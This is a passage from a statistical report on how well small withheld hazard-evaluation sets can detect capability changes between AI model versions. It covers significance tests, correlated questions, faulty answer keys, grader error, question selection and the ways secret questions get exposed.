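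A second example has 198 questions and also accounts for randomness in the answers. Miller assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so for each version the variance of the rates is 1/12 and the average answer variance is 1/6. With $\omega^2$ still at 1/9, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

The example contains a small error. Under the even spread, $\omega^2$ equals $(1-r)/6$, where $r$ is now the correlation between the two versions' success rates. Miller gives the correlation as 0.5, which would make $\omega^2$ 1/12, but the example's value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, the two results would be 12.9 and 6.8 points, so the conclusion hardly changes.

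The table applies Miller's assumptions, with $\omega^2$ at 1/9, to other sizes. Each entry is the minimum detectable difference in percentage points.

| Questions | One answer each | Ten answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 23.8 | 20.9 |
| 50 | 26.4 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

With 50 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable difference from about 26 points to 15, but more answers cannot lower it below about 13. The remaining uncertainty comes from $\omega^2$ and shrinks only when the evaluator adds questions.

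That floor is lower when the two versions are more alike. If the new version is a light revision and its success rates have a correlation of 0.9 with the old one's, the floor at 50 questions drops to about 5 points, and ten answers per question from each version get within 4 points of it. Miller recommends estimating all three variance terms from earlier results, which an evaluator can do after running two versions several times.

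### What repeated answers can and can't do

Extra answers cost computing time but no new secret questions, so they are an obvious first step for the owner of a small withheld set. Wang found that they usually help a lot. Across most of the tests and pairs of models in the study, answer randomness contributed more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical differences needed for significance near a score of 50%:

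| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work much better together because they remove different kinds of noise. The differences in the table are observed differences that just reach significance. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large, which is 3 to 6 points in the last row. Under Miller's assumptions, the floor for 164 questions would be about 7 points, so the models in Wang's data were evidently more alike than Miller's hypothetical pair.

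The Virology Capabilities Test may be an exception. If SecureBio's ±0.3 points for GPT-5.5 is the standard error of a ten-run average, scores typically differed by only about a point between runs, and collecting more answers to each question would add little precision.

Miller advises against removing randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. In a true-or-false test where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question. Repeated answers no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce it. If a model answers without reasoning first, evaluators can do better by scoring the probability it assigns to the correct option, which gives the benefit of unlimited answers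 from a single run.

Some evaluators report only the variation between repeated runs and ignore the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) connects this to the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", an error that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973, in which researchers treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as the only ones that matter. Sometimes the particular questions are the only ones that matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test covers ten target pathogens, and an evaluator can ignore $\omega^2$ if they care only about those ten, but not if they want to generalise to other pathogens.

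Wang uses a case like this one to show that an average score can also overstate a practical change. Suppose the old version answers every question correctly 60% of the time and the new one 90%. The average rises by 30 points, yet a user who asked either version many times and took the most common answer would get almost everything right. For a hazard test, the average fairly measures what someone learns by asking once, but it may understate how capable the old version already was for someone who asks many times.

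### Counting the questions that flip

When each version answers each question once, a paired comparison depends only on the flips, which are the questions that exactly one version gets right. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, can't show which version is better. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the new version gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one does. If the versions are equally good, each flip is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$.

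McNemar's test asks how surprising the split between $b$ and $c$ would be for such a coin. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call it the standard test for comparing two systems on the same items. Its exact form, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, takes the probability directly from the binomial distribution:

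$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $P$ is 1. If all $b$ flips go the same way, $P$ is $2\times(1/2)^b$. Five such flips give 6.25%, which is above the 5% level, and six give 3.1%. No result with fewer than six flips can therefore be significant at that level, whatever the size of the set. Six flips in the same direction change the score by 30 percentage points on a 20-question set, 12 points on a 50-question set and 6 points on a 100-question set.

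The requirement rises as soon as any questions flip back:

| Questions lost | Gains needed | Net change, 20 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 points | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 | impossible | 26 | 13 |

Astra scored about six answers below Sol on World Class Bio. With one answer per question from each model, that gap would be significant only if Sol had correctly answered every question Astra did, plus six more.

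These are the smallest results that can reach significance, so a test can reliably detect only larger true changes. Even if the new version still correctly answers every question the old one did, the true rise must be about 37 percentage points on 20 questions, 15 on 50 or 8 on 100 to give an 80% chance of seeing at least six gains.

A common approximation puts the minimum detectable difference between two versions at $2.80\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of the $n$ questions on which they disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses it to explain why a 3-point gain between two similar systems can be stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain between systems that often disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-question benchmark in twelve languages, uses a stricter 1% significance level. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on only 3.6% of questions, but the smallest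 detectable difference is still 3.6 points, which is larger than the gap between any two of them.

The approximation fails on very small sets. For the roughly 26 questions in one language, *PolyRoute* lists a detectable difference of 11.6 points between systems that disagree on 3% of questions. This is impossible, because two scores can't differ by more than the share of questions on which the systems disagree. To reach significance at the 1% level, the exact test requires at least eight disagreements, all favoring the same system, which is a difference of 31 points on 26 questions. Evaluators with sets this small should use the exact test.

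Some flips occur even when the model hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, twice on the same 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Running requests one at a time cut such flips from 16 to 4, so most came from the way servers process several requests together. McNemar's test allows for these flips because chance produces them equally in both directions, and a split of nine to six is unremarkable ($P = 0.61$). But the flips make a real improvement harder to detect, as the table shows.

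One success, rather than six, seems enough to show a change when a model does something that no earlier model could do. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, which a model could not solve by a lucky guess. But such successes are rare, so most tests made of such problems would yield no information, and once models start to solve some of the problems, the ordinary statistics apply again.

A new model version may also solve a question for the first time without having gained a new ability. Xu and colleagues found 25 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all of 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts, the same untrained model solved seven of them once each. If a new version solves a hazard question for the first time, an evaluator should therefore give the old version many more attempts before concluding that the ability is new.

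### Why significant differences are often exaggerated

When a test has low power, the differences that reach significance usually overstate the true difference. Card and colleagues introduced this problem to language researchers, using ideas from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. They imagine a 500-item test on which a new model's true accuracy is 2 points higher than the old model's. The two models agree on 90% of items, the new model alone is right on 6%, and the old model alone is right on 4%.

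At that rate of disagreement, an observed difference must reach about 2.8 points to be significant. A typical result of 2 points is too small, so the difference is significant only when chance has enlarged it. In Card and colleagues' simulations, the test detected the improvement about 25% of the time, and the significant differences averaged 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the average exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

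On a withheld set of 50 questions, the six-flip minimum can make a detected gain look larger than it is. Suppose a new version gains on 5% of all such questions and loses none. It will show six or more gains on the set less than 4% of the time, and the measured rise will then be at least 12 points, 2.4 times the real one. A developer who believed the 12-point figure could plan a follow-up test too small to detect a 5-point rise, and take its negative result as proof that the first alarm was false.

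When a test has very little power, even the direction of a significant change is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the true effect 9.7 times on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. A tiny test could therefore show a significant fall in hazard knowledge even though the new version is slightly more capable.

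In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own answers made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, refusals appeared to fall by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three replicates of the refusal test gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point fall was significant. If they had run only that replicate, they would have reported a serious loss of safety. Instead, they concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points.

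Choosing the top-ranked model has a similar effect, even without a significance test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflates the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming benchmark, by 0.9 points. That is slightly more than the 0.8 points by which each new record typically raised the best score in 2025.

### Accepting more false alarms

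The calculations so far use the conventional 5% level, which suits hazard testing poorly because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The usual 80% power is also just a convention. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies the errors that arise when researchers use models to label text, points out that there is no formal standard for power and that the right balance depends on the application.

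The first adjustment is to test only for rises in the score. A two-sided test at the 5% level splits its false alarms evenly between rises and falls, so it falsely flags a rise in only 2.5% of unchanged versions. An evaluator who cares only about rises can accept a false-alarm rate of 5% for them, or higher. The table shows the effect on a 50-question set with ten answers per question, under Miller's assumptions.

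| False alarms for a rise | Rise detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 10-point rise | Fall in the odds of a 10-point rise if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15.1 points | 46% | 1.8-fold |
| 5% | 13.4 points | 59% | 2.3-fold |
| 10% | 11.4 points | 72% | 3.2-fold |
| 20% | 9.0 points | 85% | 5.2-fold |

At the 20% level, the evaluator catches 85% of true 10-point rises instead of 46%. Detecting equally small rises at the usual level would take about 2.8 times as many questions. The minimum number of one-way flips on the exact test also falls from six to three, which makes exaggeration less severe. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that Kaur applies to clean red-teaming results, here comparing a version that has risen by 10 points with one that hasn't changed. A test without an alarm barely lowers the odds of such a rise at the usual level, but is reasonably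 good evidence against it at the 20% level.

A looser alarm level makes each alarm weaker evidence of a real rise. At the 2.5% level, an alarm multiplies the odds of a 10-point rise by about 18, but at 20% only by about 4. A factor of 4 would be a poor basis for restricting a model, but it is enough to justify further testing, such as an uplift trial. The case for a loose level is therefore strongest when an alarm leads to such testing, and weaker if each alarm immediately brings restrictions or if the evaluator screens many versions with the same set and the false alarms add up.

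Relaxing the significance level can't make up for a set that is far too small. With the same 50 questions and a 20% false-alarm rate, the test still misses a true 5-point rise 46% of the time. With one answer per question instead of ten, the detectable rise at that rate is about 16 points, slightly worse than the 15 points detectable with ten answers at the conventional level. Collecting more answers is the better first step because it adds power without adding false alarms.

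An evaluator can also assume, as in the threshold tests above, that the new version's score has risen by an unacceptable amount until the results show otherwise. Suppose the limit is a 10-point rise and the evaluator accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a version that has risen by that much. To pass on the same 50 questions with ten answers each, a version must show a measured rise of about 1 point or less. An unchanged version would pass only 59% of the time and would otherwise go on to further testing. With 100 questions, the measured rise could be as high as 3.7 points, and an unchanged version would pass about 83% of the time.

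## How many independent questions the set really contains

The formulas so far assume that every question is an independent draw with a correct answer key and a reliable grader. In real sets, several questions may concern the same laboratory protocol, an expert may write down a wrong answer, and a grader may reject a right one. The count used in the formulas should therefore be the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent, correctly keyed questions that would provide the same information as the set. It can easily be less than half the actual count.

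### Questions that share a scenario

Question writers often base several questions on one scenario, such as a virus culture that fails to grow, because working out the scenario is most of the labour. A model then tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it knows the protocol. The correlation between results on two questions from the same scenario, $\rho$, is 0 if the questions have nothing in common and 1 if the model always passes or fails the whole scenario.

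Suppose each scenario has $m$ questions and each result has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a scenario's total is then

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. The standard error grows by its square root, and the effective number of questions is $n$ divided by it. For 60 questions in 12 scenarios of five, and a score of 50%, the results are:

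| Correlation within a scenario | Design effect | Effective questions | Standard error | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 6.5 points | ±13 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 43 | 7.6 | ±15 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 27 | 9.6 | ±19 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 20 | 11.2 | ±22 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12 | 14.4 | ±28 |

Writing more questions about the same 12 scenarios soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 12/0.3 = 40, however many questions each scenario has. Spreading the original 60 questions over 30 scenarios, two to each, would raise the effective number from 27 to 46.

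An evaluator with question-by-question results can estimate the loss directly. Miller's clustered standard error can be written compactly as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $D_c$ is the number of right answers in scenario $c$ minus the number expected there from the average score on the whole set. When successes and failures within a scenario are unrelated, they partly cancel and $D_c$ stays small. When they come together, $D_c$ grows, and so does the standard error. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three public tests: DROP and RACE-H, which ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios.

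| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides roughly a third of the information. The ratios imply correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The figures for DROP and RACE-H are probably a little high because their groups differ in size. Nobody seems to have published such a ratio for a withheld hazard set, but with correlations in this range, the 60-question example would have between 20 and 43 effective questions.

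Miller's formula works well with hundreds of groups but less well with 12. With only one group, it gives a standard error of zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Two standard corrections are to multiply the variance by 12/11 and to replace 1.96 with 2.20, the value for 12 groups. Even with both corrections, the standard error could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

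Repeated runs provide a useful check, because answers to two different questions about a scenario can't, on average, agree more closely than two answers to the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between repeated attempts by running GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test for AI assistants that use tools. The correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where it scored 6.6%, and reached 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier levels. If an evaluator finds a correlation of 0.6 between repeated attempts on the 60-question set, the design effect for single answers is at most 3.4, and the set contains at least 17 effective questions.

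Paired comparisons between versions have the same problem, because a new version that has learned one more protocol may gain all five questions about it at once. Miller's formula handles this if the evaluator applies it to the question-by-question differences. The exact test for flips doesn't, because it treats each flip as independent. It needs at least six one-way flips, and six gains from two scenarios are much closer to two independent events than to six. A safe alternative is to count scenarios instead of questions, so that at least six scenarios must improve and none get worse.

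### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a share $e$ of the questions have unusable keys, and a model's knowledge has no effect on how it scores on them. If the new version's true score is $\delta$ higher, the measured difference will on average be

$$(1-e)\,\delta + e \times 0 = (1-e)\,\delta$$

The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so if a fraction $e$ of the keys are bad, it rises by a factor of $1/(1-e)^2$. An evaluator needs 23% more questions if 10% of the keys are bad, 56% more if 20% are bad, and 125% more if a third are bad.

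This assumes that the bad questions are as noisy as the good ones. If every model always fails them, they add no noise, and the set behaves like a smaller clean one. The required number then rises only by a factor of $1/(1-e)$. On a multiple-choice test, the loss can be worse than the formula implies. When the key marks a wrong option as correct, a model that switches from that option to the right answer loses the mark. With four options, and wrong guesses spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the measured difference shrinks to $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}e$ times the real one.

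Bad answer keys do more harm to a threshold test than to a comparison. On OpenAI's 60-question tacit knowledge set, 13 questions that no model could pass would cap every score at 78%, below the 80% threshold, so even a perfectly informed model would look safe. Thresholds set by human experts on the same questions are less affected, because the bad keys lower the experts' scores too.

### Does secrecy hide errors?

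FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private, gives some evidence on this. When Epoch AI first released the set, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the group knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

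The corrected version came out on June 12, 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. If all the affected problems had added only noise, the old set would have had the statistical power of about 118 good problems.

The errors probably also distorted the conclusions people drew from the set. In the October 2025 analysis, models had between them solved 57% of the problems in the three lower tiers at least once. Epoch AI allowed for 10% bad problems and judged that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But the later revision changed or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, so the models may already have solved most of the sound ones. The solved problems and the sound ones can't match exactly, because a model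 can sometimes reproduce a faulty answer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors would therefore have been a problem for an evaluator who applies a fixed threshold, but not for one who only ranks models.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery, since outsiders couldn't compare their answers with the key. But the problems are also so hard that a typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the review relied on AI help that was much weaker a year earlier. Without an equally hard public set for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the delay secrecy caused. Hazard questions have both disadvantages, since few people can check them and even fewer have permission to see them.

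The owner of a withheld set can look for errors in the answer key without publishing anything. A question's key may be wrong if several strong models agree on an answer it rejects, or if weaker models do better on the question than stronger ones. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) discard questions on which weaker models do better, because such questions are useless for measuring ability. For a hazard set, it would be better to send these questions back to an expert to check the key. After any correction, the owner has to regrade the saved answers from earlier model versions, or the next comparison will mix the effect of the correction with differences between the models.

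### Graders who make mistakes

Open questions avoid lucky guesses, but someone has to grade the answers, and increasingly that is another language model. Suppose the grader accepts a share $u$ of right answers and rejects a share $v$ of wrong ones. A model with true score $p$ then gets an average score of

$$pu + (1-p)(1-v)$$

and the difference between two versions shrinks by the factor $u+v-1$. A grader that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer reduces a 10-point gain to 8 points, which raises the required number of questions by 56%. The same grader gives a model that knows nothing a score of 10%.

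Random mistakes of this kind only hide differences, but a grader that favours one version's writing style creates false ones. Adding questions then makes a false positive more likely, because the false difference stays the same while the standard error falls. Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests on a language model's raw grades. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most likely when the grader agreed "almost perfectly" with humans. A grader can therefore agree closely with humans on average while its remaining disagreements favour one model.

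The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, in which humans grade a random sample of the answers and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the average grade:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{mean model grade} + \text{mean of (human grade} - \text{model grade) on the sample}$$

Say the grader gives a model 60%, and in a sample of 25 answers the humans reject three that it accepted and accept one that it rejected. The correction is −2/25, which lowers the score by 8 points to 52%. But the correction itself has a standard error of about 8 points, as large as that of a score on 40 independent questions. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades to apply it. With 60 questions and one answer each, it makes more sense for experts to grade everything. The method becomes worthwhile when an evaluator collects ten answers per question from each version and has 1,200 answers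 to grade.

Graders also become outdated. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that graders trained on weaker models' answers lose accuracy when they grade stronger models. Graders trained on the stronger models' answers graded the weaker models' answers about as accurately as the earlier graders did. This suggests comparing two versions of a model by keeping the old version's answers and marking both sets with the same up-to-date grader.

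These losses combine. Take the 60 questions in 12 scenarios with a correlation of 0.3, and add 10% unusable keys and a grader that is right 90% of the time. For comparing two scores near 50%, the set is worth about 19 independent questions with perfect keys and perfect grading. (Multiplying the separate losses would give 14, but random errors also weaken the correlation between questions in a scenario.)

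### Splitting one set into subject scores

An overall score can hide a dangerous strength in one subject. If a set covers five subjects equally and a new version of a model gains 30 points in virology alone, the total rises by only 6. Evaluators therefore have good reason to report each subject separately.

But a set of 100 questions gives only 20 to each subject. Under Miller's assumptions with ten answers per question, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 24 points per subject, compared with about 11 for the whole set. Five separate tests at the 5% level also produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time when nothing has changed. The 30-point gain in virology would show up in the subject score, but a 15-point gain would usually go undetected in both the subject score and the total. An evaluator who knows beforehand which subject matters most should write more questions about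 it.

### Choosing questions that carry more information

The owner of a set can also try to learn more from each question. A question that every plausible model answers correctly can't distinguish one model from another, and neither can one that they all fail. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, makes this precise. In its two-parameter model, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

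$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination $a$ describes how sharply that chance rises as ability passes $b$.

The Fisher information of a question measures how much an answer to it reduces uncertainty about $\theta$. It is the square of the rate at which the success probability changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result. Since the rate of change is $aP(1-P)$ and the variance is $P(1-P)$,

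$$I(\theta) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

Information from independent questions adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is $1/\sqrt{\sum I}$. (Questions from the same scenario aren't independent, so their information adds up to less.)

| Chance of a right answer | Information compared with a 50% question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 30% or 70% | 84% |
| 20% or 80% | 64% |
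| 10% or 90% | 36% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% |

This is consistent with the earlier result that a score's standard error is largest at 50%, because the score also responds much more to a change in ability there. On a set where a model already gets 95% right, the score is precise but hardly moves when the model improves.

Information also grows with the square of $a$, so a question that separates models twice as sharply gives as much information as four ordinary ones. Whatever the ability of the model being tested, the best questions for a threshold test are steep ones that a model exactly at the threshold would get right about half the time. Kaur's advice to choose questions that capable models nearly always pass and weaker ones nearly always fail means choosing questions with a high $a$ at the threshold.

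### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. The evaluator starts with a rough guess at the model's ability and asks the question that is most informative at that level. After each answer, they update the estimate and choose the next question, stopping when the standard error is small enough.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tried this on an AI agent that changed from day to day, which is close to testing successive versions. The agent answered questions about a company's data, and its developers' full test of 519 questions took about three hours to run. She and Lin collected 574 runs over 52 days, estimated each question's parameters from the first 28 days, then measured how well a partial test would have predicted the full score on later days. With 100 questions, a random selection was off by 2.9 points on average.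 An adaptive test that assumed a single ability did no better, while one that allowed for several abilities was off by 2.0. With 200 questions, the average errors were 1.8 points for random selection, 1.4 for the single-ability test and 1.0 for the test that allowed for several.

In practice, She and Lin chose a simpler method. They sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal slices and took the middle question of each to form a fixed subset. The subset's error was 2.7 points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 200.

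Information-based selection does not always show a gain over random choice. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tests two such selection rules and finds that neither reliably recovers the ranking from a full benchmark better than random choice does, at any subset size. The task was easy, because the reference ranking came from the same fitted model, and random subsets already did well.

Adaptive testing helps the owner of a small withheld set only if there is a larger bank to draw from, or if asking fewer questions is an advantage in itself. She and Lin measured the error against the score on all 519 questions, but those questions are themselves a sample, so that score has a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Selecting from them saves computing time but adds no information about the wider question population. The owner of 60 secret questions can usually ask all 60, and no selection of them contains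 more information than the whole set.

An evaluator also has to estimate the parameters from other models' results. Balkır and colleagues estimated difficulties from 17 models at four temperature settings each, and calculated that this initial work saves resources overall only after about 70 further model evaluations. Few hazard sets will ever be used that many times, and each model used for calibration is one more system that receives the secret questions. With results from only a handful of earlier versions, an evaluator can sort questions roughly by difficulty but can't estimate $a$ with any confidence.

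### When small subsets rank models no better than random ones

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, ran the most direct test of whether careful selection can make a tiny set reliable. They used four public benchmarks, ranging from 448 to about 12,000 questions, and the recorded answers of several hundred models. In each of 50 trials, they randomly split the models into source models, used to select the questions, and target models, used to test the selection. They compared four selection methods with plain and subject-balanced random sampling on subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions.

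The study measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before each subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, the models had to be 20 points apart for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory. Anchor Points, which picks questions that represent groups of similarly behaving ones, did best at this size. Even so, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

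The advantage over random sampling disappeared at about 250 questions on the three large benchmarks and at 200 on the small one. With that many questions, every method could rank models 2 points apart. With 500 MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks performed as well as random sampling, and with 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method.

Models of similar ability were harder to separate. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With 25 questions, no method could reliably rank those pairs. Successive versions of one model are likely to be at least as close in score.

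Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also a lenient standard, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. It requires a true difference of only about 0.84 standard errors, whereas the minimum detectable difference used for comparing versions is 2.80 standard errors. If a subset just meets Yauney and colleagues' standard for models 4 points apart, the models would therefore have to differ by roughly 13 points for the subset to give a significant result with 80% power.

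Most withheld hazard sets fall in the range where selection helped, but the selection methods had thousands of questions to choose from and up to 300 models to learn from. A hazard evaluator who writes 80 questions and keeps the best 60 has far less room to improve the set through selection.

### Why a selection made on old models may fail on new ones

*Scales++* (2025) points out that these selection methods depend entirely on a table of how earlier models answered each question. That table goes out of date partly because questions become too easy. If a new version's chance of answering a question correctly has risen from 50% to 95%, the question provides four fifths less information. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) followed a single model through its training and found that the most informative questions in a common-sense test changed drastically.

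The pattern of successes can also change between old and new models. Suppose every old model that passed question 7 also passed questions 8 to 12. A selection method would keep question 7 and drop the other five as redundant. A new model trained on different material might pass question 7 and fail the other five, and the shortened test would overrate it. The opposite case is more dangerous in a hazard test, because the shortened test would underrate a model that fails question 7 but knows the rest.

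Yauney and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem, because they divided the models at random, which made the source and target models equally recent on average. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used 19 benchmarks to test 11 methods of predicting a full score from a subset. Accuracy fell markedly when the new models were stronger than those used to fit the method, and in that case few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. A method that Zhang and colleagues devised did beat it consistently, but by a modest amount. They conclude that such prediction fails where evaluators most need it, on new models of unknown capability.

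She and Lin got better results, with fixed subsets that also worked on five other families of agents without new calibration. However, their subsets were a large part of the benchmark and covered the whole range of difficulty. Covering the whole range also suits a withheld set that has to last for several versions, because questions that today's models almost always fail contribute little now but will be the informative ones later. A threshold test is less vulnerable to rising ability, because the threshold is fixed and so is the difficulty at which questions are most useful.

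### Borrowing strength across subjects and versions

Hierarchical Bayesian models offer a way to get more out of 20 questions per subject without writing new ones. They assume that a model's true scores in different subjects vary around a common average $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\tau$. If subject $j$ has an observed score $\bar y_j$ with standard error $\sigma$, the estimate of its true score is

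$$w\,\bar y_j + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The noisier a subject's score, the more its estimate moves towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and across many subjects it makes the estimates more accurate overall. The same structure can also group questions within scenarios and scenarios within subjects.

Shrinkage can make a hazard test understate a model's ability in a dangerous subject. Suppose a model averages 50% over five subjects of 20 questions but scores 70% in virology. The standard error for one subject is about 11 points. If $\tau$ is 8 points, $w$ is about a third and the virology estimate falls to 57%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The evaluator would then see only about a 2% chance that the true virology score is 70% or more. If $\tau$ is 20 points, the estimate is 65% and that chance rises to about 31%.

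The conclusion therefore depends on $\tau$, which is hard to estimate from only five subjects. A small value favours the conclusion that no subject is unusual, and wrongly concluding that is the more serious mistake here. An evaluator who uses such a model should choose a prior that gives non-negligible probability to large values of $\tau$ and base decisions on the upper end of the resulting range.

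Borrowing from earlier versions carries the same risk. If past updates typically changed the true score by 3 points, and the new comparison has a standard error of 5, a measured rise of 15 points shrinks to an estimated rise of about 4. That estimate is sensible for a routine update but badly wrong for a version trained in a new way. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) supports giving more weight to the new version's own results. Its system predicts a newly released model's benchmark scores from earlier models' scores, and a small initial test of the new model improved the predictions more than adding further old models did.

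## How the size of a set affects the risk of exposure

Every calculation so far favours a larger set, but a larger set may also be more likely to leak, depending on how questions get out. The usual objection is that each extra question is one more secret to keep. Exposure is any event that makes a question accessible to a developer's system or to someone outside the small trusted group. Exposure doesn't always lead to leakage, because the developer may never train on the question.

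### How questions get out

A question's writers and reviewers see it before any model does, and the experts who set the human baseline see it too. Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to copy. Gorney and Wollack, in *Does Item Format Affect Test Security?*, point out that these questions display every option each time they are shown, so a test-taker can take away the whole question and find the answer later. Anyone with a record of the prompts sent to a model can do the same.

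Open answers also need grading after every run. If the grader is a language model on another company's servers, grading can expose more than running the test did, because the grader's prompt usually contains the reference answer as well as the question.

Evaluators often publish a few samples to show a test's format while keeping the rest of the questions secret. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the public format as a possible reason for Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the secret ones.

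A funder may have a right to see the questions. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Epoch AI concedes in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it announced the partnership without explaining the agreement's terms on data access and ownership.

The most important route of exposure is the test itself. An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run it privately, but a proprietary model normally runs on its developer's servers. The developer then receives every prompt in plain text, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals*. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the prompts could still end up in a later training run by accident. A model with web search could also send parts of a secret question to a search engine.

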